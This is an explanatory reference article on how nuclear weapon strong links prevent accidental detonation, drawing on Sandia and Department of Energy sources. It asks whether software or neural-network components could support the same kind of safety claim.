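# Can software or a learned AI component do the job of a nuclear weapon's strong link?

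## How nuclear weapons are kept from detonating by accident

A strong link is a safety device inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the energy that would set the weapon off until it receives a particular signal, which people send on purpose and an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming and safety systems of American warheads, worked out the approach behind it by 1972, and the first bomb built that way entered the stockpile in 1977, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). None of the 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980 produced even a partial nuclear detonation. The designers of strong links go beyond that record and claim that a weapon will stay safe in accidents nobody has thought of.

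### From separate cores to sealed weapons

An implosion weapon has a pit of plutonium or highly enriched uranium at its center, surrounded by a shell of chemical high explosive. To fire the weapon, an electrical system charges a capacitor, which then releases its energy into the detonators. The detonators set off the shell in a coordinated way, and the blast compresses the pit so that it sustains a chain reaction, which releases its energy in about a microsecond. A crash or fire would more likely set off the explosive at one point. That can scatter plutonium, but designers shape the weapon so that it should produce almost no nuclear yield. Strong links guard against a different accident, in which the firing system works normally but at the wrong time.

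To prevent accidental detonation, crews kept the nuclear material for early weapons in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, often in the bomb bay during flight. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because there was no weapon until it was assembled. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no risk of a nuclear explosion because the capsule had not been inserted.

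The practice was too slow for the Cold War, when a force might have only minutes of warning and could not spend them assembling bombs. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) lists other drawbacks: the capsules were hard to keep track of, they exposed workers to more radiation, and nobody could insert one into a missile warhead in flight. In the late 1950s the laboratories therefore moved to sealed designs, with the pit built in at the factory. After that, only switches and similar components kept the energy that could fire the explosive from reaching it. Military leaders were confident in these components, and in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the risk of an accidental detonation as a "negligible factor", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

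A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Weapon designers call this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because every switch added to prevent an accident is another part that can fail and leave a dud. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the Army objected for this reason when Sandia's engineers pressed for an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s. A 1959 Sandia study described the problem as "playing percentages" and concluded that anyone who wanted useful weapons would have to give up some safety.

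### The early switches and the Goldsboro accident

The safety switches of the 1950s used an air gap between electrical contacts to keep firing signals away from the critical parts. In most of them, a small motor powered by the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply closed the gap. In normal service, this happened only when the crew moved a control in the aircraft from "safe" to "ready". But 28 volts from any source would turn the motor. Fire chars insulation and melts circuit boards, and a breaking airframe brings loose wires together. Plummer and Greenwood judged it relatively "easy" for the voltage to reach the motor this way. The same damage could then send power through the closed contacts into the firing circuit. A crew member could also knock the control by accident or play with it out of boredom.

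A second kind of device closed a circuit only when it sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery. It offered little protection if an aircraft broke up in flight, because a bomb that fell from it would go through much the same conditions as one the crew had released.

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed structurally near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the plane broke up in the air. Two 4-megaton Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. The breakup pulled the lanyards that extracted the first bomb's safing pins, starting its power generator. Its parachute opened, and other devices came on, including a thermal battery. In reports that the National Security Archive (2022) published in fuller form, Sandia's investigators found that the bomb went through its normal arming sequence on the way down, except that its arm/safe switch was at "safe". The bomb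 landed nearly intact.

The second bomb fell free and broke apart. Without a parachute, its high-voltage battery never started, so it was much further from detonating than the first. Its switch is still more disturbing, because the impact had turned the indicator drum to "armed" without a command from anyone. The impact had also damaged the contacts needed to carry the current.

The switch on the first Goldsboro bomb worked as its designers intended, but it was the only safeguard left. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, found that the breakup and the fall had damaged or operated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He also pointed to several occasions on which aircraft had flown with that switch already enabled because of shorted wires or human error. He concluded that the bomb "did not possess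 adequate safety" for airborne alert, as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. Jones's conclusion was right, because nothing in the switch's construction guaranteed that it would stay at "safe", and the second bomb showed how a crash could move it.

### One in a billion and one in a million

For years American agencies had no common way to state how unlikely an accidental detonation had to be. One Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and concluded that the yearly risk should be no more than 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. Some analysts calculated the chance of a detonation once an accident had happened, while others multiplied that by the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one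 weapon or to all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, settled the matter in a letter of March 14, 1968, to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of building the weapons. Wolfgang presents the letter as a response to two B-52 crashes that spread radioactive material, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates the episode to 1967–1968, which suggests that the work began before Thule. Walske set two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

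- In normal environments, one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per weapon over its whole lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, one in a million (10⁻⁶) per weapon for each accident or exposure.

Normal environments are the conditions of storage, transport and operation that a weapon must survive in full working order. In abnormal environments, such as a fire, a crash or a lightning strike, the weapon must remain safe but need not remain reliable.

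The second limit assumes that the weapon is already in an accident, such as a fire. Safer aircraft and better-trained crews make crashes rarer, but they don't help a weapon meet this limit. Both limits apply only before the weapon receives its "prearm" signal, the first step of intended use, and cover only malfunctions of its components. They don't cover a person sending the right signal without authority, which weapon designers treat as a separate problem under the name "use control."

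The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), Order 452.1G of August 5, 2026, still uses both numbers. It replaces Walske's prearm signal with "enabling input stimuli", a broader term for the signals or physical conditions that operate a weapon's safety devices. The order makes the two limits design requirements. They are also the position that the department's nuclear security agency takes into negotiations with the military over each new or refurbished weapon. The order counts any nuclear energy release equal to four pounds of TNT or more as a nuclear detonation, so even a tiny fraction of a weapon's yield would be a failure.

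### The strong link and the parts around it

Sandia's engineers concluded from accidents and tests that they could not meet such limits by improving the old switches one at a time. They chose instead to protect a small part of the weapon very well, and four terms describe how.

The exclusion region is the volume around the parts essential for detonation. Barriers enclose it and keep out energy at levels that could cause a nuclear yield. A completely closed barrier would make the weapon safe but unusable, so part of the barrier is a strong link, a rugged mechanical device that blocks energy while shut and lets it through once open. The strong link opens in response to the unique signal, a pattern of events that engineers choose because neither ordinary operation nor an accident is likely to produce it. The pattern often has 24 events, and in most designs a single wrong one locks the device.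 The weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, and designers build it to fail early and permanently. It is often the firing capacitor, made from materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must break long before the surrounding steel fails.

In a crash, stray current may run anywhere in the wreck, but the barrier keeps it out of the exclusion region, and the strong link stays shut because the current lacks the pattern of the unique signal. Even a 28-volt supply, which was enough to turn the motor of a 1950s switch, cannot open the strong link without that pattern. A long fire will eventually soften the barrier and the strong link, but by then the weak link, which ideally sits beside them and takes the same heat, has already melted, so the weapon cannot fire even if energy gets through. The strong link therefore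 only has to outlast the weak link. Weapons typically carry two strong links of different construction, each with its own signal, so that one flaw is less likely to defeat both.

These protections need no power, sensors or decisions during an accident, so engineers call them passive. An active protection has to detect the danger or respond to it, so it can fail by not acting.

### Testing and proof, programs and learning

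To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a safety device fails less than once in a million accidents, an engineer would need about three million independent tests without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and for a rate of one in a million this falls to 0.05 at about three million tests. Wolfgang gives a lower figure of tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but even that is more than the laboratories would ever build.

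Three million tests would also not be enough unless they were a fair sample of real accidents, and nobody has a complete list of possible accidents to sample from. In 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire with five nuclear weapons aboard. The weapons went from severe cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Donnell (2011) draws the general conclusion in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that "it is impossible to test-in safety".

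A proof starts from stated premises and reaches a conclusion that holds in every case the premises cover, including cases nobody has imagined. For example, if a weak link's material melts at a known temperature and the strong link survives well above that temperature, the weak link will fail before the strong link in any fire that heats both equally, whether the fire burns jet fuel, rocket propellant or a warehouse. A first-principles claim is a safety claim that engineers derive in this way from physical or mathematical laws and confirm with tests.

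A proof that a weapon is safe can fail because its premises are wrong. Early analysts in the weapons program assumed that soldered joints would melt open in a fire and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. On those assumptions, Plummer and Greenwood recount, they built large tables of probabilities and later fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how separate failures could combine into a detonation. The logic may have been sound, but the assumptions had no technical basis and some were badly wrong. Engineers find such errors by testing, which is far better for checking an argument's premises than for directly establishing a tiny probability.

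Programmed and learned components run on the same kind of computer, and both may give the same output every time for the same input, but they differ in what a reviewer can check. Someone writes a programmed component instruction by instruction. A program that closes a valve when pressure passes ten bar contains a line with that rule in it, and a reviewer can compare the line with the specification, the precise statement of what the system must and must not do. With a learned component, such as a neural network, people choose the general structure, the example data and a measure of success, and a training procedure then adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs score well. A network trained on records of past pressure failures may close the valve at the right moments, but it has no line containing the ten-bar rule for a reviewer to read. Its designers may also never have written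 a complete specification to compare it with, since people often turn to learning because they cannot write the rule down.

Strong links have stayed mechanical, which Plummer and Greenwood attribute to mechanisms being predictable and deterministic. But the always/never problem also arises in computer-controlled industrial plants and in AI systems able to take harmful actions, where no mechanism could recognize the danger or do the work. Engineers claim that a strong link will stay shut, even under conditions nobody listed, until someone deliberately opens it. Can anything built from software, or placed around a neural network, support the same kind of claim?

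## How a strong link's safety claim is built from physics

*Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) describes four design steps that engineers at Sandia follow, and the strong link comes in the third. The steps use the principles of incompatibility, isolation and inoperability. The safety claim depends mostly on the order in which parts of the weapon respond to an accident, and much less than one might expect on the strong link alone.

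### The four design steps

The first step is to make the weapon incompatible with every form and level of energy except the correct sequence of intended, authorized and unambiguous inputs. Incompatibility means using energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident. For example, designers choose arming and firing signals that don't resemble the electricity normally found in an aircraft. Brewer treats incompatibility as the dominant principle because engineers must know what energy can operate a part before they can know what to keep away from it or at what point it has stopped working.

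To find out, they work from the inside of the weapon outward. They begin with the explosive around the nuclear material. A violent shock or a fire could set off this explosive directly, a route Brewer calls the back door. Next they add the detonators, which a lightning strike might fire if the weapon is damaged. This route is the side door. They then add the weapon's own power source and capacitor, so the intended firing path, called the front door, can operate at the wrong time. A strong link is placed in that path, so it can't prevent a blow from setting off the explosive directly.

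A usable weapon can't be incompatible with every form of energy, because its detonators have to respond to one. In the second step, engineers therefore isolate any part that unintended energy could operate, or fit a feature that keeps the part disabled until people want to use it. Isolation means predictably separating weapon elements from compatible energy. Donnell points out that every barrier lets some energy through, so engineers must also work out how much the parts inside can safely receive.

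The third step is to put a strong link in the barrier so that people can still fire the weapon on purpose. The strong link must be incompatible with everything except its own signal. Otherwise, something else could operate it and open a path through the barrier to the detonators.

The fourth step adds the weak link, for accidents severe enough to defeat the barrier or the strong link. It relies on the principle of inoperability, which means that weapon elements predictably become unable to function. In an example from Donnell's slides, the weak link is a capacitor that fails at 300°F, and the strong link holds until 1,100°F. The worst case is a fire from one direction, which may heat the strong link first. The 800°F gap has to be large enough that the capacitor still fails before the strong link does.

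### Inherent, passive and active safety

Brewer ranks safety features by how little has to happen for them to work. In the slides for his 2014 paper, he calls inherent safety "best", passive safety "good" and active safety "fine". The last two ratings apply only if the physics and chemistry are solid for the relevant environments.

An inherent safety feature removes the hazard through the choice of material and design, so that no change in the device can make it dangerous. Early bombs were inherently safe while their nuclear capsules were stored elsewhere. This option is not available in sealed weapons. A strong link is a passive feature, which ranks second to an inherent one.

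Brewer's example of a passive feature is a racing driver's harness, which restrains the driver without changing state. An airbag is active because it must detect the crash and inflate. An aircraft engine is also active because it keeps passengers safe only while it runs.

The weak link is harder to classify as passive because it changes state. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, describes a passive feature as one that is already safe and needs no change, so a capacitor that must first melt would not qualify. His 2014 paper explicitly counts it as passive. The 2014 reading is more useful because the heat of the accident itself melts the capacitor, and nothing has to detect the fire or decide how to respond.

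Brewer would use active measures only where inherent or passive ones cannot do the job, and he accepts that an airliner, which has to fly safely again and again, will need more of them. A nuclear weapon suits passive protection unusually well, since it works once and spends nearly all its life unpowered in storage. For any active measure, Brewer would require an engineer to show from physics that the sensor will still sense and the actuator will still move in every relevant environment, including a fire that is burning both of them.

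### How the unique signal works

The signal that opens a strong link may travel from the crew through an aircraft's wiring and computers, and nobody can predict what those will do in a crash. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) explains that Sandia's engineers dealt with this by choosing a signal that damaged equipment is very unlikely to produce. Only the device where people enter the signal and the strong link that receives it then have to behave predictably in an accident, rather than the whole route.

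The signal is a sequence of events, each of type A or type B, such as a short or a long electrical pulse. Mueller and colleagues compare it to a maze with 24 forks and no way back. At each step, the right event moves a mechanism in the strong link forward, and the wrong event locks it. Steel teeth determine which event is right. An accident can easily produce single pulses, but the engineers don't try to prevent that and rely entirely on the order of the events.

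Twenty-four choices between A and B give about 16.8 million patterns. An accident would have one chance in 16.8 million of producing the right one only if accidents behaved like coin tosses. Suppose the right pattern were 23 As followed by one B, and a damaged circuit produced As 23 times out of 24. The chance of a match would be (23/24)²³ × (1/24), or about one in 64.

The engineers solve this by using 12 As and 12 Bs. If each event is an A with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a match is *p*¹²(1 − *p*)¹². This chance is highest, at one in 16.8 million, when *p* is one half, so any bias toward A or B makes an accidental match less likely.

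But a strictly alternating pattern also has 12 of each, and a loose wire swinging between two contacts might produce it every time. So the engineers also balance the four possible pairs (AA, AB, BA and BB), which protects against accidents where each event depends on the one before. They have no such proof for accidents where an event depends on more than one earlier event, so they rely on rules drawn from experience, such as allowing no more than four identical events in a row and rejecting periodic patterns.

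Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, warns that nobody can put the chance of accidentally duplicating a signal of *n* events as low as (1/2)ⁿ. Mueller and colleagues allow for this by estimating that unrecognized flaws can reduce the pattern's protection by two to three orders of magnitude. Even a reduction of three orders would leave the chance of accidental duplication at about one in 17,000, which is below the target of one in a thousand for a whole safety subsystem.

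### Why nothing may store the signal

These calculations assume that an accident has to produce the events one at a time. If a memory chip between the crew and the strong link holds the pattern, a single fault can send all of it. Equipment that stores any of the pattern can also filter out wrong events that would have locked the strong link. Mueller and colleagues therefore require that the equipment on this route hold no part of the pattern, carry one event at a time and treat every event alike. A computer on the route may convert an A event from one electrical form to another, but it must not handle two events together.

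The pattern can be stored in a separate plug or key, which the crew inserts only when they intend to use the weapon. The strong link's teeth also encode the pattern, just as the pins of a door lock encode the shape of its key. But the teeth can only block wrong events and have no way to send the correct ones.

To check for hidden storage, Brewer (2009) asks in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* which parts of the system would need modification if the signal were changed. The source of the signal and the teeth of the strong link obviously would. If anything else has to change, part of the signal was stored there. Mueller and colleagues asked nearly the same question in 1992.

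One existing design shows what the check can catch. An older type of strong link, which the crew could reset and try again, used a longer signal of 47 events. To save effort, crews entered it with eight keystrokes on a keyboard, and a processor further down the line, often near the weapon, expanded these into the full sequence. This worked only because the processor already held the arrangement of the events, and many other patterns would have needed a different processor. Eight keystrokes allow at most 4.3 billion combinations, against 141 trillion patterns of 47 events. The loss of protection is far greater than that ratio suggests, because the engineers' formula gives a worst-case chance of one in four if each keystroke can depend on the one before.

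Sandia has not always followed the rule. In one kind of aircraft bomb, a buffer holds the signal until release so that the crew can still cancel. In other designs, a device inside the system supplies one of the two signals when it senses the motion of a real launch or drop. The Goldsboro accident showed that a breakup in flight can produce very similar motion. Mueller and colleagues accept both arrangements, but the buffer, the sensed conditions and the launch command then become safety-critical. According to Cooper, the goal by the early 1980s had become two unrelated signals, both started by people.

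### Multiplying three subsystems

Sandia's engineers decided that no single safety device could meet the limit of one in a million per accident. They divided the job among subsystems, each of which should fail no more than once in a thousand times. A modern weapon has three. Two must work in accidents and the third in normal conditions. Over the weapon's life in normal conditions all three count, and the multiplication is simple:

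1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

In an accident only two of them count, which gives one in a million. These are the two limits that Walske set in 1968.

The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems are independent. In general, the chance that both A and B fail is the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. Suppose A fails in one accident in 1,000, and in a tenth of those cases the same event also defeats B. Both then fail in one accident in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit, although each subsystem may still meet its own target.

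A statistician would test for independence by observing many failures, but modern weapons have had far too few for that. Brewer, quoting a statistics textbook, writes that calling events independent without such data is "a necessarily subjective endeavour". So when engineers call two subsystems independent, they are judging that no single cause will defeat both.

Brewer tries to make that judgment more systematic by asking that subsystems work by different means, act at different times and sit behind different barriers. In one of his examples, the first interlock needs ten seconds to operate and the second locks again unless it operates within 300 milliseconds, so a single brief surge or steady current is unlikely to open both. He also warns that a shared cause can affect subsystems at different times. Corrosion can eat through an outer barrier and reach the inner one months or years later.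 Technicians can also follow a mistaken written procedure on one component this year and on a matching component the next.

Such differences make independence more believable but don't quantify it. The factor of one in a thousand is also partly a judgment, since Brewer says that engineers cannot collect the data to support it across all relevant conditions. Brewer acknowledges this in his 2018 slides, where he writes that the laboratory *asserts* that a weapon meets its limits. Sandia's executives make that assertion after hearing from the design team and from a separate assessment group, founded in 1968, which has its own funding and managers. Separate reviewers are a sensible precaution, although Brewer notes that people who check others' work tend to expect few errors and so miss more of them. "One in a billion" is best read as a design target supported by an argument rather than by measurement.

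### Accidents nobody listed

The part of the claim that doesn't depend on these numbers is stronger. Donnell defines assured safety as a design that stays safe in any accident, including those the designers didn't account for. Designers can aim for this because the argument is about the weapon's parts and depends very little on the accident. It requires only that the weak link fail before the barrier or the strong link does.

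This greatly reduces the analysis needed. *A thematic approach to system safety* (1998), a Sandia paper, says engineers need not set an upper limit on how severe an accident can be or test a long list of scenarios with different directions and sequences of damage. An extremely hot fire may even be less of a worry than a moderate one, because it destroys the weak link sooner.

Melting temperatures can't be used to predict how parts respond to a crushing force, so each kind of stress needs its own physical premise. Donnell's definition of a weak link reflects this by requiring it to fail predictably in *specific* abnormal environments. The argument covers unlisted accidents if they involve only stresses that the engineers have understood, in combinations where the weak link still fails before the strong link. It gives no assurance against a kind of stress that nobody thought of, and Donnell's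 slides leave open whether there are still "Black Swans lurking".

Sandia has also looked for other principles that could support a safety claim equally well. Cooper's *Deriving and applying generally applicable safety principles* (1998) reports on a study of what might be useful outside nuclear weapons. Cooper writes that, "not surprisingly", the study found no further first principles based on physical laws. The strategies it did identify were parts or combinations of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Another Sandia paper, *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems*, applies the same three principles to the controls of a gas furnace. The study doesn't prove that no other principles exist, and the people who did it came from the laboratory that had developed the original three. But given its result, anyone who proposes a new kind of strong link should say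 which of the three it uses, or what other law it rests on.

### Where the claim can fail

Physics guarantees a material's behavior only if that material is actually in the weapon. Workers assemble strong links by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers, and one electrical model has 180 unique parts and 250 pieces in all, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*. A wrong alloy or a misplaced spring would make the device unsafe even if the design were sound on paper. Inspectors often cannot test how a finished strong link would behave in an accident without destroying it, so Sandia relies on strict control of designs, materials and manufacturing, and on later destructive tests of samples. This reliance on manufacturing control and sampling is probably the part of the safety claim least based on first principles.

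Aging is a similar problem. Brewer distinguishes an ideal level of safety, which physics and chemistry assure in all relevant environments, from the level a weapon achieves after compromises over cost, reliability and military use. The achieved level can have stated exceptions, and he expects it to change with aging and maintenance. Seals, springs and surfaces change with age even though melting points don't, so the premises of the safety claim have to be rechecked for as long as the weapon is in service.

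The safety claim does not cover human intent. A strong link opens for anyone who supplies the right signal, and the pattern is usually not secret. Mueller and colleagues say that the precautions where people enter the pattern are aimed at the "friendly fiddler", someone who plays with the controls, and not at a determined adversary. Brewer lists willful interference among the things that can defeat a passive feature. An open strong link is very good evidence that somebody meant to send the signal, but it cannot show that the person had the authority to send it or was right to do so.

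### Five tests for a strong-link analogue

The rest of this reference uses the following five tests to compare a strong link with very different devices. The tests are this reference's summary of the material above, and neither Brewer nor Sandia presents them as a list.

1. **Unstored opening signal.** The information that opens the gate comes from outside, and the system behind the gate neither holds it nor can work it out. Brewer's question about changing the signal is the way to check.
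2. **Passive blocking.** The gate stays shut without power, detection, computation or a decision. An active gate would need equally solid grounds for saying that it will act in every relevant condition.
3. **A short argument that covers unlisted conditions.** A reviewer can follow the claim from a few stated laws to its conclusion, and the argument does not depend on a complete list of accidents.
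4. **Independence.** Where the claim multiplies the failure rates of several protections, someone has given specific reasons why one cause will not defeat them all.
5. **No path around the gate.** Everything that could cause the harm has to pass through the gate, as energy has to pass through the strong link when the barrier around the exclusion region is intact.

Strong links themselves don't fully pass all five tests. Some designs have stored a signal, and the case for independence always includes judgment. It would be unfair to hold software to a higher standard than strong links, but if a candidate fails any of these tests outright, its safety claim is of a different kind from a strong link's.

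## Where nuclear weapons exclude software and where they use it

American designers keep software out of the strong link, but they use it elsewhere in the weapon and in the aircraft and missiles that send the strong link its signal. The exclusion appears to be a design practice, since the main public rules don't ban software in the strong link.

### What designers exclude

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, writes in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that designers have avoided software in the measures that prevent accidental detonation. They relied instead on simple mechanical systems, which can give very high assurance.

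Her statement covers only the prevention of accidental detonation. Nuclear command, control and communications, the much larger system through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to the weapons, already contains a lot of software. Leveson concludes that avoiding software in critical functions "will not be possible going forward", but she is writing about nuclear systems in general and doesn't predict that strong links will become programmable.

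For command systems, she would minimize software wherever hardware is easier to assure. She would prohibit AI entirely because she considers it "unassurable", and she doesn't expect any analysis method to change that in the foreseeable future. This is her engineering judgment, and she gives little argument about AI specifically.

Her argument about ordinary software is more developed. Traditional safety analysis assumes that component failures cause accidents, but software can cause an accident while doing exactly what its designers specified. In one of her examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as instructed. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

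Leveson's remedy is to analyze how parts interact as well as how each one fails. In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency used her method to look for ways the American missile defense system might launch an interceptor by mistake. The analysts published a fictionalized version of their findings. In one scenario, a command meant for a test can reach a launch station connected to live interceptors without any part breaking, because the station has only just been connected and has not yet reported the change.

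Leveson thinks good software is possible. She praises the Space Shuttle's flight software for its extraordinarily low number of errors, which she attributes to detailed requirements, extensive testing and close control by NASA. But she says claims that the software is "bug-free" are untrue. A low error count is impressive, but it's a different kind of evidence from the physical argument for a strong link.

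### What the public rules require

Neither the U.S. Department of Energy's order of August 2026 nor the Air Force's manual on nuclear weapon software forbids software in a strong link. Classified requirements could ban it, but the order's one classified attachment is about use control, including how long equipment must delay someone trying to use a weapon without authority.

Even so, a software strong link would be hard to reconcile with the order's definitions. The order describes the modern approach to detonation safety as an electrical isolation design that uses "multiple, passive safety subsystems". A program is not passive, because it needs power and has to compute something before it can act. Anyone proposing a programmable strong link would need to explain why the weapon still met this definition or argue for a different approach.

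The order also ranks the protective measures that the department and its contractors use when they work with nuclear explosives:

1. They must eliminate the hazard unless that is impossible or impractical.
2. If the hazard remains, they should use engineered measures, such as design features, and should prefer passive measures to active ones.
3. Where engineered measures cannot do the job, they should use administrative measures, such as procedures.

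This ranking resembles Brewer's order of inherent, passive and active safety, but it is only a preference and allows active measures. It applies to operations such as assembling or dismantling a weapon, while separate standards cover the weapon's design.

The standard for these operations also differs from a strong link's safety claim. It requires two independent measures for each credible scenario that could lead to an accidental detonation, and each measure must be able to stop it. Someone therefore has to identify the scenarios first, whereas Donnell's idea of assured safety is meant to cover accidents nobody listed. According to the order, the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

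Other parts of the order imply that weapons contain digital components. The order defines "digital assurance" as the measures that make digital technologies work as required and protect them from subversion. The definition covers technologies that carry out functions within a nuclear weapon and those used to design, build or test one. Examples include processors, memory devices, firmware (software stored in a hardware device) and field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Contractors must keep checking that the digital components in stockpiled weapons meet their requirements. The order does not identify which weapon functions depend on these components.

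Digital assurance is part of a program to prevent deliberate subversion. Strong links don't face that problem in the same way, because their safety claim excludes determined adversaries. A digital part needs protection from both accidents and attackers, and an attacker can search for an input that a random accident would almost never produce.

### Planning for software to fail

At a 2019 workshop on nuclear explosive safety, Philip Huffman of Sandia taught that "software will fail". In his slides, *Safety Threats from Electronic Products* (2019), he explains that programs are too large and complex for engineers to remove every defect, and that finding the rarest failures would take too many test cases. He concludes that engineers must inspect and test their software but also contain its failures, so that a defect doesn't lead to a catastrophe.

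His case histories, which include the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, show how containment can go wrong. In 1990 AT&T lost half of its long-distance telephone service for nine hours. Its software was highly tested and had many fault-tolerance features, but the defect was in one of the routines that handled faults. In 1996 the main computer of an Ariane 5 rocket crashed during launch, and control passed to a backup that had already crashed because it was running the same software.

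A second copy of a program can protect against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because both copies will make the same mistake when given the same input. Engineers therefore cannot multiply the copies' failure rates to meet the Walske limits. Huffman lists several ways to keep a defect from causing an accident, including separately written versions of a program and "watchdogs", which monitor whether a program is still running on time. He also calls for measures that are independent as well as redundant.

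Moving the program from a processor to a configurable chip doesn't solve the problem. Engineers specify the chip's circuits in a language much like ordinary code, and Huffman writes that programmable logic "only differs in the media". He adds that hardware is not inherently trustworthy, because someone could insert a hidden circuit during design or fabrication. A mechanical strong link avoids these particular risks because it has no code.

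### Software on the way to the strong link

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), known as DAFMAN 91-119, governs much of the software outside the warhead, in the aircraft, missiles and ground equipment the Air Force is responsible for. Software that the Department of Energy has qualified for its own equipment generally needs no separate Air Force certification. Like Huffman, the Air Force treats configurable chips as software, and it also applies the manual to custom-made chips.

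The manual is built around "critical signals", which are actions or messages that help to ready a weapon for use or make it safe again. They include the code that authorizes use, the prearm signal, the commands to launch or release the weapon, and the command to return it to a safe state. Software that can affect these signals must meet requirements such as the following:

- The code may not contain the pattern of the prearm unique signal in a directly usable form. The software may assemble the pattern only when an operator acts, and it must overwrite the pattern after sending it.
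- The software may issue the final command to launch or release a weapon only after two distinct human actions that nobody could perform inadvertently. Prearming the weapon can count as one of them.
- A program must not be able to change its own instructions, and no general-purpose computer may form part of a component that affects critical signals.

The Air Force's requirement on the prearm signal has the same purpose as Sandia's rule against storing any part of the unique signal, but it is weaker. Its wording seems to allow a scrambled copy, and the requirement to overwrite the pattern implies that the software may hold all of it for a while. Brewer's question about changing the signal would reveal a scrambled copy, because a new signal would require new code.

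The manual also describes a safer arrangement, in which a component passes along an encrypted signal that it cannot interpret or meaningfully alter. The Air Force considers such a component to have no safety impact on the signal. This arrangement is much closer to what Mueller and colleagues had in mind.

After the crew has prearmed a weapon, its safety can depend on software taking action. If a program fails to pass on an arming signal, the weapon stays safe, and the Air Force treats the failure as a reliability problem. But if the crew withdraws its consent and the program fails to relay the withdrawal, the weapon may remain ready for use, which is a safety failure. The software must therefore recognize the change and send the safing command in time, which makes it an active protection. Walske's limits don't cover this stage because they end at the prearm signal.

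The manual suggests reducing dependence on a large program by placing a small device between the main processor and the weapon function. The device monitors a regular "keep alive" message and switches off all critical functions if the message stops. Because this is all it does, engineers can check it far more thoroughly than the main program. Huffman recommends this kind of containment, but the device can only detect that a program has stopped. It can't detect whether a program that is still sending messages is working correctly.

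For the most demanding reviews, the Air Force requires a verification team that is independent of the developers in management, funding and technical work. The team looks for sabotage and unintended actions as well as ordinary errors. It should examine the source code, which must be intelligible and easy to audit even if another program generated it. A neural network would probably fail such a review. The manual counts data files that affect a weapon's operation as software, so the network's learned numbers would also count, and an auditor cannot read rules from those numbers. The review would have much the same effect as the prohibition on AI that Leveson wants, at least for critical signals.

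These requirements come from the version of the manual that the Air Force amended in August 2022, and they may change. More than 80 specialists from government and industry met for three days to rewrite the manual, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the work to June 2025, with publication expected later that year.

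### The argument over digital upgrades

Older American weapons used analog signals and mechanical switches for most operations. *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (Epifanovskaya, 2022) gives two reasons why newer designs depend more on software. The main one is that bombers such as the B-2 and the new B-21 communicate through digital interfaces, so the weapons they carry must do so too. The other is that development is faster. Engineers can fix a fault in a processor-based design by changing a few lines of code and test it again immediately, while the same change to a custom chip from a secure factory can take months.

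The second advantage is smaller than it seems, because the Air Force requires changed code to go through the complete testing process again. Ease of change also creates a risk. Epifanovskaya worries that an attacker could reprogram a weapon. A mechanical strong link doesn't have this risk because a message can't alter its steel teeth.

Epifanovskaya, a former systems engineer in the nuclear weapons complex, argues that software testing cannot show that a weapon meets the Walske limits, because even a small program can have far too many states to test. Four 32-bit variables have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of values, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 10²⁸ years. She concludes that weapons with embedded software cannot meet the limits unless designers plan for testing from the start and use mathematical methods to analyze the code.

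She is right about testing, but her conclusion is too broad. Testing alone cannot show that a mechanical strong link meets the limits either, so its designers rely on a physical argument. That argument still works in a weapon that contains a lot of software, as long as the software cannot produce the unique signal or bypass the barrier. A closed strong link blocks current from a faulty processor outside the exclusion region in the same way that it blocks any other stray current.

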